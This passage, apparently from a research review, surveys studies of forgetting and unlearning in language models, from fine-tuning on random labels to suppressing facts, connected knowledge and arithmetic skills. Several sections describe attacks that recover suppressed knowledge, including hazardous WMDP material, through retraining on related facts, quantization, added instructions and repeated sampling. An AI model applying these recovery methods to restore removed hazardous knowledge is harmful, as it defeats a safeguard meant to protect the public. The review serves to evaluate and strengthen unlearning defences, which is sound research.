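$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

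where $\mu$ is common to all inputs, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to one of them, and $\alpha$ is the degree of overlap. The common shift grows at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The total variance of such inputs is $1-\alpha$, so a low-variance task is one where a single change spreads easily from the training questions to new ones. That fits the result for the 19 tasks, though Palit and colleagues studied the learning of new facts and not random answers. In their experiments the model shifted towards a different set of answers. A model that guesses on RTE still uses the same two words and has only stopped choosing between them correctly.

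The conjecture fits the task table poorly. Six of the 13 tasks with fixed labels fell to chance, including RTE, QNLI, CoLA and BoolQ, compared with two of the six tasks with free-text answers, ARC Challenge and COPA. That difference is in the expected direction, but CREAK, MRPC, MultiNLI and ToxiGen also have fixed labels and ended between 0.77 and 0.80. The average final accuracy is 0.65 for both groups. Leaving out WNLI, whose score is suspect, and MathQA, which had little accuracy to lose, gives a very small difference, with averages of 0.62 for fixed labels and 0.66 for free text. Cutting three-label tasks down to two options may complicate the comparison, since the pair of labels then varies between questions. But this doesn't explain the poor fit, because MultiNLI and CB both have three labels, and MultiNLI resisted while CB fell to chance.

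At best, then, fixed labels make it possible, but not likely, that one change will suppress a whole task. Researchers could test this directly with Palit and colleagues' technique, by removing the strongest direction from each weight update in a model that guesses on RTE and checking whether the right answers come back.

Work on relearning gives the form of a question a larger role. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Training it afterward on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same wording revived the forgotten names more than training it on differently worded questions about the forgotten authors. Rephrasing the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made the forgetting faster and more durable, which seems to conflict with the idea that varied text is harder to suppress.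 However, they used other unlearning methods and varied the wording of a fixed set of facts, while the variance across a benchmark also reflects differences in subject.

### What remains inside the model

The amount of information that survived doesn't seem to explain why some tasks yielded and others resisted. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to judge from a hidden state whether a question came with its right answer or a wrong one. They did this for the pretrained model, after fine-tuning on correct answers, and after fine-tuning on random answers, testing each probe on unseen questions. Probe accuracy barely changed between the stages, even on tasks where the model itself had begun to guess. The probes used hidden states from the fifth-last layer, but most layers gave comparable results, apart from the very early and very late ones. Fine-tuning on random answers therefore probably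 changed how the model turns its internal state into an answer and left most of the earlier processing alone.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that the probe and the model learn separately, and reviews experiments in which probes picked up properties that were useless for the model's own task. A probe can also learn the task from its training examples, or memorize them. This is a real danger here because the hidden states often had more dimensions than there were examples, although Zhang and colleagues used regularization and early stopping to limit it. As a stricter check, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing the two scores. Without such a control, the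 probes' absolute accuracy means little. Comparing accuracy between stages is more informative, since an overly capable probe would have the same advantage at each stage.

Retraining tests whether a model can still use the knowledge it has kept. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. When the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions, it could answer nearly all of the other half. Even at the end of the training on new people, retraining still brought accuracy on that other half to 96%. The retraining could not have supplied those answers, because the two halves didn't overlap.

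In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why behaviour changes much sooner than the representations behind it. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions but continued to interpret them correctly in context for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

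The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$:

$$t_{\text{behaviour}}\propto\frac1\eta,\qquad t_{\text{representation}}\propto\frac1{\eta^2}$$

A consistent training signal moves the weights a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random noise partly cancels out, so it moves them a distance proportional to only $\eta\sqrt t$. Luo and colleagues attribute the suppression of behaviour to the consistent signal and the later damage to accumulated noise. With a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and the damage takes a hundred times as many. Zhang and colleagues chose a low rate to make forgetting gradual, and if this account is right, that choice also helps keep representations intact. The two studies used different optimizers, though, so step counts from one don't apply to the other.

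The same separation appeared in a model that Luo and colleagues trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing in French well before step 100, but its internal distinction between coherent and scrambled French faded later. Until that distinction faded, the model recovered its French immediately when French text was added back to the training data. Larger coding models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, showed the pattern only in some cases.

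The theory also predicts which behaviour disappears first. If $m$ is the number of expansions the fine-tuning text retains for each symbol, the time to suppress a rule at level $\ell$ of the grammar grows as $m^{\ell/2}$. With three expansions retained, each extra level takes about 1.7 times as long. Rules that show up in neighbouring words have the strongest training signal, so they disappear before rules that govern long stretches of text. It is unclear whether this explains the results on the 19 tasks, with grammar near the surface and science further down. Entailment can depend on the whole of two sentences, yet it yielded in most of its variants, and nobody has measured the strength of these signals for real benchmarks.

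### Which questions go first

Zhang and colleagues could not use confidence or the other measures to predict which individual questions within a task the model would forget. Forgetting was weakly but consistently related to the order of learning, and the questions the model learned first were typically the last it forgot.

To measure this, they counted a question as forgotten once the model's confidence in the right answer fell to 0.6 or below. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers again, with a different learning rate, and recorded when its confidence on each question returned to at least 0.6. They dropped questions that the model never forgot or never learned, and then any task with 100 or fewer questions left.

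The "learning" here is relearning, so the relation may simply reflect how far each question had fallen. A question that slipped below 0.6 late in the random-answer training may have ended only just below it, and would then need very little retraining to return. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relation is weak because fine-tuning mostly adapts a model to a task it can already do, so the order may depend more on the model's starting point than on the difficulty of each question.

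The evidence from image classifiers is stronger. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) trained ten networks on half of the categories in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, and then on the other half. They recorded how early each network learned each picture during the first round, so the measure did not depend on later forgetting. After the second round, the networks tended to remember the pictures they had learned early. The correlation was 0.995, but it was calculated from averages over groups of pictures that similar numbers of networks remembered, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual pictures. Readers should not expect nearly that accuracy for a single picture, let alone for a single question put to a language model.

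More elaborate forecasts can fail too. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict which facts a model would lose during ordinary fine-tuning. They nudged the weights in selected directions and measured how much the gap between the right answer and its strongest rival changed. These measurements predicted the effect of other small nudges with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of actual forgetting failed. In one model, forgetting a single fact required a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked.

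They had more success with the modest aim of identifying facts that would probably survive. Let $a$ be a fact's safety margin (roughly, how far the right answer stays ahead) and $R$ a bound on the error caused by shifts, during training, in the fact's sensitivity to weight changes. A bound that covered only facts with $R<a$ held in all 112 of their test conditions. A simpler version that ignored $R$ failed in 14 of them, always on facts with $R\ge a$. These runs lasted 40 or 80 steps, whereas the random-answer training could last more than 30,000, so measurements at the start would probably have been of little use there.

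### Other training, other casualties

The abilities that resist training on random answers aren't necessarily the ones that survive other kinds of training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training to follow instructions or reason. They counted each question that went from right to wrong, with a correction for lucky guesses, across almost 30 combinations of model and training. After instruction tuning, losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. After training on random answers, science questions were among the most resistant. Part of this contrast may come from the questions, since elementary science probably appears far more often in pretraining text than obscure cultural facts do. Still, the contrast is evidence against any fixed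 ranking of abilities by how easily a model loses them. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that forgetting varied considerably with the task type, training stage and model.

The model's spare capacity matters as well. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens of text per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight had almost no spare capacity, and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Capacity can't explain why Llama 2 lost RTE and kept ARC Easy, because both tasks share the same network. But a small model trained on far more text might lose a different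 amount, or even different tasks.

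## Are single facts easier to suppress than connected world knowledge?

A single fact should be the easiest thing to remove from a model, because a developer can write it down in full, train against it and test whether the model still produces it. General knowledge can't be written down in full, and performance on some commonsense tasks barely changed after training on random answers. But a model that stops giving a fact may still contain it, and facts differ greatly in how much other information in the model could be used to infer them.

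### Testing whether a model has lost a fact

The invented authors in TOFU can't appear in pretraining text, so researchers first teach them to the model by fine-tuning. They can then compare the result of suppression with a model that never saw those authors. No such model is available for facts about real people, but these facts are closer to what a developer would have to suppress in practice. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark of this kind, RWKU, which covers 200 famous people and has 13,131 questions about what the model should forget and 11,379 about neighbouring facts it should keep. WMDP is closest to the hazards that worry developers, but some of its questions require a skill as well as a fact, and several can depend on the same piece of information.

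Direct answers disappear less readily than one might expect. Qian and colleagues measure the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

Six unlearning methods were tested on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. On direct questions, forget quality ranged from 6% to 80%, with a median of 54%, so a typical run removed only about half of the model's accuracy.

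A model that no longer answers a question directly may still give the answer when the question is slightly different. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 methods in *Erasing Without Remembering* and found that the models still recalled paraphrased answers. The facts also remained in the models' intermediate layers, as shown by how highly the answer's first token ranked among the possible next tokens at each layer. Their own method, PERMU, lowers the probability of all the tokens associated with an answer, and it pushed that rank down across the layers. But the gain on rewording was modest. Compared with other methods, PERMU made rephrased answers at most 4.1% less likely on the original questions and at most 9.4% less likely on reworded ones.

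### Bringing facts back by teaching others

Retraining is a stricter test, but a model retrained on the facts it was supposed to lose may answer correctly only because it has learned them again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by retraining the model on some of the suppressed facts and testing it on others.

They define removal in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the answer if

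$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, perfect unlearning would have produced weights that did not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack.

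For each kind of fact, the researchers divided the questions into five groups of 157. They suppressed the facts in all five groups in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. The facts from pretraining were the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The researchers wrote the facts as plain text for suppression and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

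The design only works if learning the first four groups of facts doesn't help a model answer questions about the fifth. Suppose the retraining data gave 1945 as the year Germany surrendered, and a test question asked when the Second World War ended in Europe. A model that had lost both facts could still work out the answer from the retraining data. If the facts are independent, it can't do this, so any missing answers that return must have survived in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random years of birth. A model that had never learned any of these years scored at most 31.2% after retraining on four groups, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

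They then compared the suppressed model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods: RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set. This rate slightly exaggerates recovery, because a model that had lost all the facts would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, but correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 62%, which is 81% of the original accuracy above chance. Stronger suppression did little to prevent recovery. Retraining restored a high score on the suppressed years even after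 RMU had cut accuracy on the retain questions to 25%.

The invented birthdays, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before suppressing them, behaved differently. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, that is close to the 31% that a model reached without ever learning them, so by this test the two methods nearly removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach the model about its fictitious authors. A method that does well on TOFU may therefore do much worse on facts from pretraining.

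A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, either. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, undoing the suppression of four groups of facts might not undo that of the fifth. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by teaching a model birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, then suppressing some of them with the earlier half frozen, so the facts had to be intact in the earlier layers. Suppression cut accuracy on the chosen birthdays from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%, so it mainly affected particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%, so the attack can recover facts suppressed this selectively.

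### Evidence of lasting loss since 2024

Most later studies also found that suppressed facts remain in the model, and some recovered them without retraining. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, identified the words in each question that had most influenced the model's correct answer before unlearning, then added an instruction to focus on those words. Averaged over six methods, this recovered 51% of the suppressed answers about recent news and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. An outsider without the original model could still guess the words without much difficulty, since they all appear in the question. The method also recovered many WMDP answers, though these questions have four options, so repeated attempts can succeed by luck.

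An even simpler attack is quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser value to save memory. Unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding cancels the change. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, quantization recovered 78% to 87% of the direct answers that gradient ascent or NPO had suppressed. Rounding adds no information about the facts, so the weights must still have contained them after unlearning.

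In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) mostly suppressed scientific abstracts and computer code, so their results concern passages of text more than separate facts. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the suppressed texts restored performance, unless unlearning had badly damaged the whole model. Some of this recovery could be new learning, because the retraining used the same texts that had been suppressed. In one run, accuracy on those texts rose to 83.8%, above the 78.9% measured before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had strengthened the relevant features, but extra training on the same texts would also explain the gain.

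Xu and colleagues did find loss that retraining failed to undo, which they call "seemingly irreversible". Repeated gradient ascent at a high learning rate cut accuracy on the forget set to zero, and retraining raised it to only 2.1%, but the model had lost almost everything else too. A more selective method, which changes only the most influential weights, cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data brought it back only to 31.5%. The side effects were considerable, with accuracy on the retain set falling from 65.5% to 51.4%. The word "seemingly" is necessary because the retraining used none of the suppressed material, which made it a weaker attack than Deeb and Roger's. Someone trying to recover hazardous knowledge would probably have a few relevant documents.

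A method can also resist one attack and fail against another. Qian and colleagues tested a method that shifts the model's attention away from important words. On Qwen3-32B, neither rounding nor the added instruction recovered any of the suppressed direct answers. Sampling several answers instead of taking the most probable one recovered 91%. PALU, which concentrates on the first tokens of an answer, resisted all three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with no more than 13% recovered. However, it halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks, and none of the three attacks involved retraining.

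### When consequences give a fact away

Connected knowledge adds another difficulty, because a model can use a fact without stating it. For example, Qian and colleagues ask about Louis Joseph, a French prince. A model might fail to name France as his country of citizenship but still know he was a citizen of a European country. Questions that take several steps of inference are called multi-hop. The researchers' benchmark has six kinds, including questions that require following a chain of facts, applying a general rule, recognizing another name for the same person or eliminating alternatives.

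Suppression affected these kinds of question unevenly. Ordinary chain questions were not reliably harder to suppress than direct ones, since models lost a smaller share of their accuracy on chain questions in only 10 of 18 combinations of model and method. Differences were clearer for the less familiar forms. For example, subtracting a task vector (the change in weights from overtraining on the forget set) removed 64% of Llama's accuracy on chain questions, but only 28% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Some methods raised accuracy on certain kinds of question, which suggests that they partly changed how the model answers instead of what it knows.

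Qian and colleagues applied their three recovery attacks. The recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, with two ties. They conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses direct retrieval and leaves the network of related facts in place. The direction is fairly consistent, but the average difference is less than four percentage points. Chance could also explain the difference, because there are far fewer continents than countries, so a model that samples several answers will more often hit the right continent. A model might also have memorized the answer to a multi-hop question separately, in which case a right answer wouldn't show that it had used the suppressed fact.

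### How many links must go?

A model may also be able to rebuild a lost fact from others it still has. Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that Ines, an invented person, was born in Portugal. That fact can still be inferred in three ways. Ines was born in St Clara's hospital, which is in Porto, which is in Portugal. Her twin, Rui, was born in Porto. She was also born in the same country as the painter Duarte, who was born in Portugal.

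The table below gives an invented figure for the model's confidence in each link.

| Link | Route | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ines was born in St Clara's | Hospital | 0.40 |
| St Clara's is in Porto | Hospital | 0.90 |
| Ines is Rui's twin | Twin | 0.45 |
| Rui was born in Porto | Twin | 0.70 |
| Porto is in Portugal | Hospital and twin | 0.98 |
| Ines and Duarte were born in the same country | Painter | 0.50 |
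| Duarte was born in Portugal | Painter | 0.80 |

Deleting the direct statement about Ines leaves all three routes open. The developer can close them by also deleting Porto's location and either link about Duarte. One further deletion wouldn't be enough, because the hospital and painter routes share no link. Menger's theorem states that the smallest number of links that must be deleted equals the largest number of routes that share no links with one another. If the routes didn't share Porto's location, the developer would have to delete three links.

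But a model loses something useful if it forgets where Porto is. A developer can account for this by treating the model's confidence in each link as the penalty for deleting it, assuming the model is surest of widely useful facts. Deleting Porto's location and the comparison with Duarte would carry a penalty of $0.98+0.50=1.48$. Deleting the three links that mention Ines carries a penalty of only $0.40+0.45+0.50=1.35$. The solution with the lowest penalty therefore deletes more facts, but they are obscure ones, and the model still knows that Porto is in Portugal.

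Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, automated this calculation. Their method starts from the subject of a fact, asks the model what it knows about it and follows the answers from one entity to the next. It also looks for related names in the model's intermediate layers that don't appear in its answers. Another language model discards routes that don't support the fact. The method then finds the set of links $C$ that solves

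$$\min_C \sum_{t\in C}u(t)\quad\text{such that } C \text{ contains at least one link on every route}$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in link $t$. An ordinary unlearning method then suppresses those links together with the original fact.

The test used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with 100 relationships from the Harry Potter books, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, chosen for having the most supporting routes. A full search of the map of the books found about 32 routes per fact for Qwen and 28 for Gemma. The next table shows the results with gradient ascent. The route score is 0 if the model is as confident as before in every supporting route and 1 if every route is broken.

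| Model | Facts suppressed | Route score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Target only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.89 |
| | Target and smallest cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.89 |
| | Target and all supports found | 0.96 | 71% | 0.87 |
| Gemma | Target only | 0.55 | 89% | 0.74 |
| | Target and smallest cut | 0.69 | 91% | 0.70 |
| | Target and all supports found | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

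The cut weakened more routes than suppressing the target alone did. On Gemma, it also avoided the collapse caused by suppressing every supporting fact. But the route score is an average, so a score of 0.93 with 32 routes could leave two fully intact, and a model needs only one good route to rebuild a fact. Wang, Niu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the supporting facts but did not test whether it could combine them to reach the suppressed one. On Gemma, their search found only about half as many routes as the full map, so the cut could easily have missed some.

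Gradient ascent weakened Qwen's supporting routes by 80% even when it trained only on the target, so links between facts can spread suppression as well as preserve knowledge. The effect depended heavily on the type of training. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, it fell to 11%. With three of the other four unlearning methods, the model became more confident in the supporting facts.

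### Claims with parts that depend on each other

A scientific claim usually has several parts, and a model may lose the connection between them before it loses the parts. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim, split them into two sets and trained the model to forget one. If the model had lost the claim itself, it should also have failed the questions in the other set.

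Training a model to forget the answers to some questions usually had little effect on its answers to other questions. For computer science claims, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set reduced OLMo 3 7B's exact-match score from 94% to 58% on the questions used in training, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set. One exception was NPO with a retain set, which reduced Llama 3 8B's score on other questions about retracted papers from 76% to 13%. That model's MMLU score also fell, from 65% to 51%, so much of the wider forgetting may have been general damage.

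The type of question mattered a lot. The table shows the share of computer science questions OLMo got wrong after the first of these runs.

| Type of question | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | Other information from the same papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| True or false | 67% | 0% | 11% |
| Fill in the blank | 39% | 17% | 82% (only 11 questions) |
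| Assertion and reason | 51% | 18% | 62% |

The assertion-and-reason questions give two statements and ask whether each is true and whether the second explains the first. Paul and colleagues describe a recurring error in which the model correctly judged both statements true but denied that one explained the other. They infer that the facts survived but the training damaged the relation between them. However, they don't count how often this happened, and the model also did badly on assertion-and-reason questions it was supposed to remain able to answer. Some of those errors must predate the training, since the original model got about 16% of all the questions in that column wrong. Still, the training may have damaged the model's handling of this question format as much as its grasp of particular claims.

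The true-or-false results are also hard to interpret. This kind of knowledge seems intact on the other questions, where the model made no errors, but it was the most impaired kind on the questions used in training. The error rate there was 67%, which is worse than guessing, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain it. The model may have learned to prefer the answer "False". If most of the statements in the training set were true and most of those in the other set were false, that preference alone would produce many errors in the first set and none in the second.

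### How the model first learned the fact

How a fact appeared in the training text also affects how well a developer can suppress it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same invented facts in different ways, then applied the same unlearning methods. They measured the trade-off between losing the chosen facts and keeping the rest, on a scale where 0.5 means the model loses both groups of facts at the same rate.

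Facts that the model had learned in three different wordings were harder to suppress than facts it had learned in one. Rewording the facts meant to be kept also protected them. Rewording both sets improved the overall trade-off between suppressing some facts and keeping others, perhaps because varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organized way.

Mixing facts together mattered more. When a biography combined a person's job, parents and children in the same passage, Wu and colleagues could hardly suppress one fact without losing the others. The score was close to 0.5 in almost every case, compared with about 0.6 or more when the model had learned each fact separately. Suppressing everything in a passage worked better, as did giving each fact its own sentence. They tested only facts that they had added by fine-tuning, but the same problems probably affect facts learned in pretraining,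 because pretraining text is full of repeated and mixed facts.

### Rare facts and common knowledge

These results suggest that a rare, isolated fact should be easier to remove than common knowledge. A random birthday appears in few wordings and can't be worked out from other facts. The boiling point of water appears in countless texts, and a model could work it out from what it knows about cooking, steam and thermometers. To remove the boiling point, a developer would have to find and block many more ways for the model to recall or infer it, and would damage more useful knowledge.

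There is little direct evidence for this comparison. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, birthdays were much harder to recover than facts from pretraining, but the birthdays were both isolated and recently added by fine-tuning. The facts from pretraining included the years of historical events. These years were independent of one another, but a model may know much else about each event, so the experiment can't separate the effect of connections from that of pretraining.

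Paul and colleagues found that, for claims from real papers, when training on one set of questions also caused errors on the other, the paper behind the claim tended to have fewer citations. This fits the idea that a model stores well-known claims in more places. But citations are only a rough substitute for how often a claim appears in training text, and the differences between group medians didn't appear in every run.

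However, when Wang, Niu and colleagues increased the number of target Harry Potter facts from 50 to 200, the average route score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They had started with the most connected facts, so the added ones had fewer supporting routes and should have been easier to suppress if only connections mattered. Gaps in the search for routes and the larger number of targets may explain the decline, but the result shows that counting connections isn't enough to predict how easily a fact can be suppressed.

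All of these studies also deal with knowledge that researchers can write down as a list of statements. The researchers didn't try to make a model forget, for example, what happens when a glass falls on a stone floor. Such knowledge would probably be even harder to remove because so many things imply it, but this is an inference. A developer could list every fact that supports an invented person's birthplace, but couldn't list everything a model has read about things that break.

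## Can a learned procedure be suppressed without wrecking general reasoning?

A procedure resembles a list of statements even less than common sense does. As in the homework tutor example, a model can learn to get particular products wrong and still multiply other numbers. Multiplication also involves adding and carrying, which the model needs for other tasks. The clearest evidence on how fine-tuning affects a procedure comes from small models that researchers built themselves, because they know exactly which procedures those models contain.

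### A thin wrapper over the old procedure

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed that fine-tuning usually leaves an old procedure in place and adds a small, localized change on top, which they called a wrapper. They compiled short programs directly into the weights of some small transformers and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

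In the main experiment, a model learned to count the letter *a*, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. They planted a shortcut in much of the fine-tuning data by making *b* occur exactly once more than *a*. A model could get these strings right by counting *a* as before and adding one. If $f(x)$ is the number of times *a* occurs in string $x$, the new answer is

$$g(f(x)),\qquad g(n)=n+1$$

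where $g$ is the wrapper. Some models had hardly ever counted *b* in pretraining. After fine-tuning on the shortcut, they did well on the new task only when the shortcut held, and their accuracy at counting *a* fell quickly. Judged by its answers alone, such a model had lost the old procedure.

But most of the procedure for counting *a* remained. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a* and made the model worse at its new task. Linear probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the model's activations. The compiled models, where attention to each letter could be inspected, still attended to *a* after fine-tuning at a low rate. A tenfold higher learning rate did more damage, lowering probe accuracy in the models that had rarely counted *b* before, so the wrapper description fits fine-tuning at a low learning rate better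 than fine-tuning in general.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count *a*. Models with plenty of earlier practice at *b* did well again after 100 to 1,000 training steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count only *b* took 4,500 steps to learn *a* and needed the higher learning rate. The paper's abstract describes the revival as taking "only a few gradient steps", which understates these figures. Where the old ability had seemed most thoroughly lost, the model needed only a third fewer steps than the comparison model. A model that had never learned to count any letter would probably have taken longer than the comparison model did.

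In this experiment, the old procedure was lost as a side effect of learning a new one. Jain and colleagues came closer to deliberate suppression. They took models that could write simple children's stories with a plot twist on request and fine-tuned them in three ways to stop including twists. The most effective way reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model included a twist in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the comparison model. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up.

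Nearly all the percentages in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is two to four stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

### Making the loss of multiplication last

If a wrapper hides a procedure that is still in the weights, training the model towards better answers may not remove the procedure. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, written both as equations and as word problems. They then wanted to make it lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They also trained a comparison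 model on more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

They began with an idealized kind of unlearning that no developer could carry out in practice, because it requires a comparison model that never had the skill. They trained the full model to copy the comparison model's output probabilities on all four operations until the two behaved almost identically. Then they taught both models multiplication and division for 500 steps. The copy learned much faster than the comparison model. A network with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the comparison model. All three models gave nearly the same answers before the 500 steps, so the difference must have come from what the copy's weights still held.

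This is a serious problem for methods that train on outputs, because the procedure would come back quickly even if the target answers were perfect.

Ordinary unlearning methods did suppress multiplication and division. Training the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on forget-set problems left accuracy at 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector, was less selective, leaving accuracy at 6.8% and 62% respectively. Fine-tuning can therefore separate even closely related operations in a small model's answers, but only with the right method. In both cases, a little retraining restored the suppressed operations.

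Lee and colleagues then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). A student with random initial weights learned addition from the suppressed model, but not its hidden multiplication. In some runs, the student was nearly as slow to relearn multiplication and division as the comparison model. Distillation helped less after RMU, probably because RMU had produced a worse teacher.

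Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for "unlearn, noise, distill on outputs". The developer first suppresses the skill with an ordinary method, then damages a copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy, and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Finally, the developer repairs the damaged copy by distilling the suppressed model's outputs into it. In these experiments, the repair ended once the copy regained 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the skills to be kept, or went through the pretraining data once.

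To measure how well this worked, let $P$ be a model's accuracy on the unwanted skill after retraining:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{never taught}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

A score of 0 means UNDO added nothing to ordinary suppression, and a score of 1 means relearning the skill was as hard as learning it would be for a model that never had it. At its strongest setting, UNDO reached about the same robustness as retraining from scratch with perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

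Slowing relearning took more damage for arithmetic than for language. In a parallel experiment, where a model with 100 million weights had to lose Korean and keep English, $\alpha=0.2$ already slowed relearning noticeably. For multiplication and division, relearning slowed meaningfully only at $\alpha=0.55$ or above. Multiplication may be harder to remove because it shares more with the skills the model has to keep, but comparing two tasks isn't enough to establish that.

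Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with about two billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP. They shrank the weights by a quarter and added no noise. The model then relearned more slowly on both biology and cybersecurity questions across seven kinds of attack. However, its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods designed to resist relearning. They attribute this drop to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is plausible but untested. Because WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about hazards, the results also don't show whether UNDO would remove a procedure from a model of this size.

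Removing one skill this way takes 60% to 80% of the compute of a pretraining run, which is a lot for a large developer. The method looks more practical for a company that already distills its large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since it could suppress the skill before distilling and use little extra compute.

### Blocking mathematics or coding while the model runs

Another approach intervenes as the model processes each request, without changing its weights. The two methods in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* had mixed success at blocking single languages, but they suppressed school mathematics and Python programming. The tests covered four models, from Gemma with 2 billion weights to Llama 3 with 70 billion.

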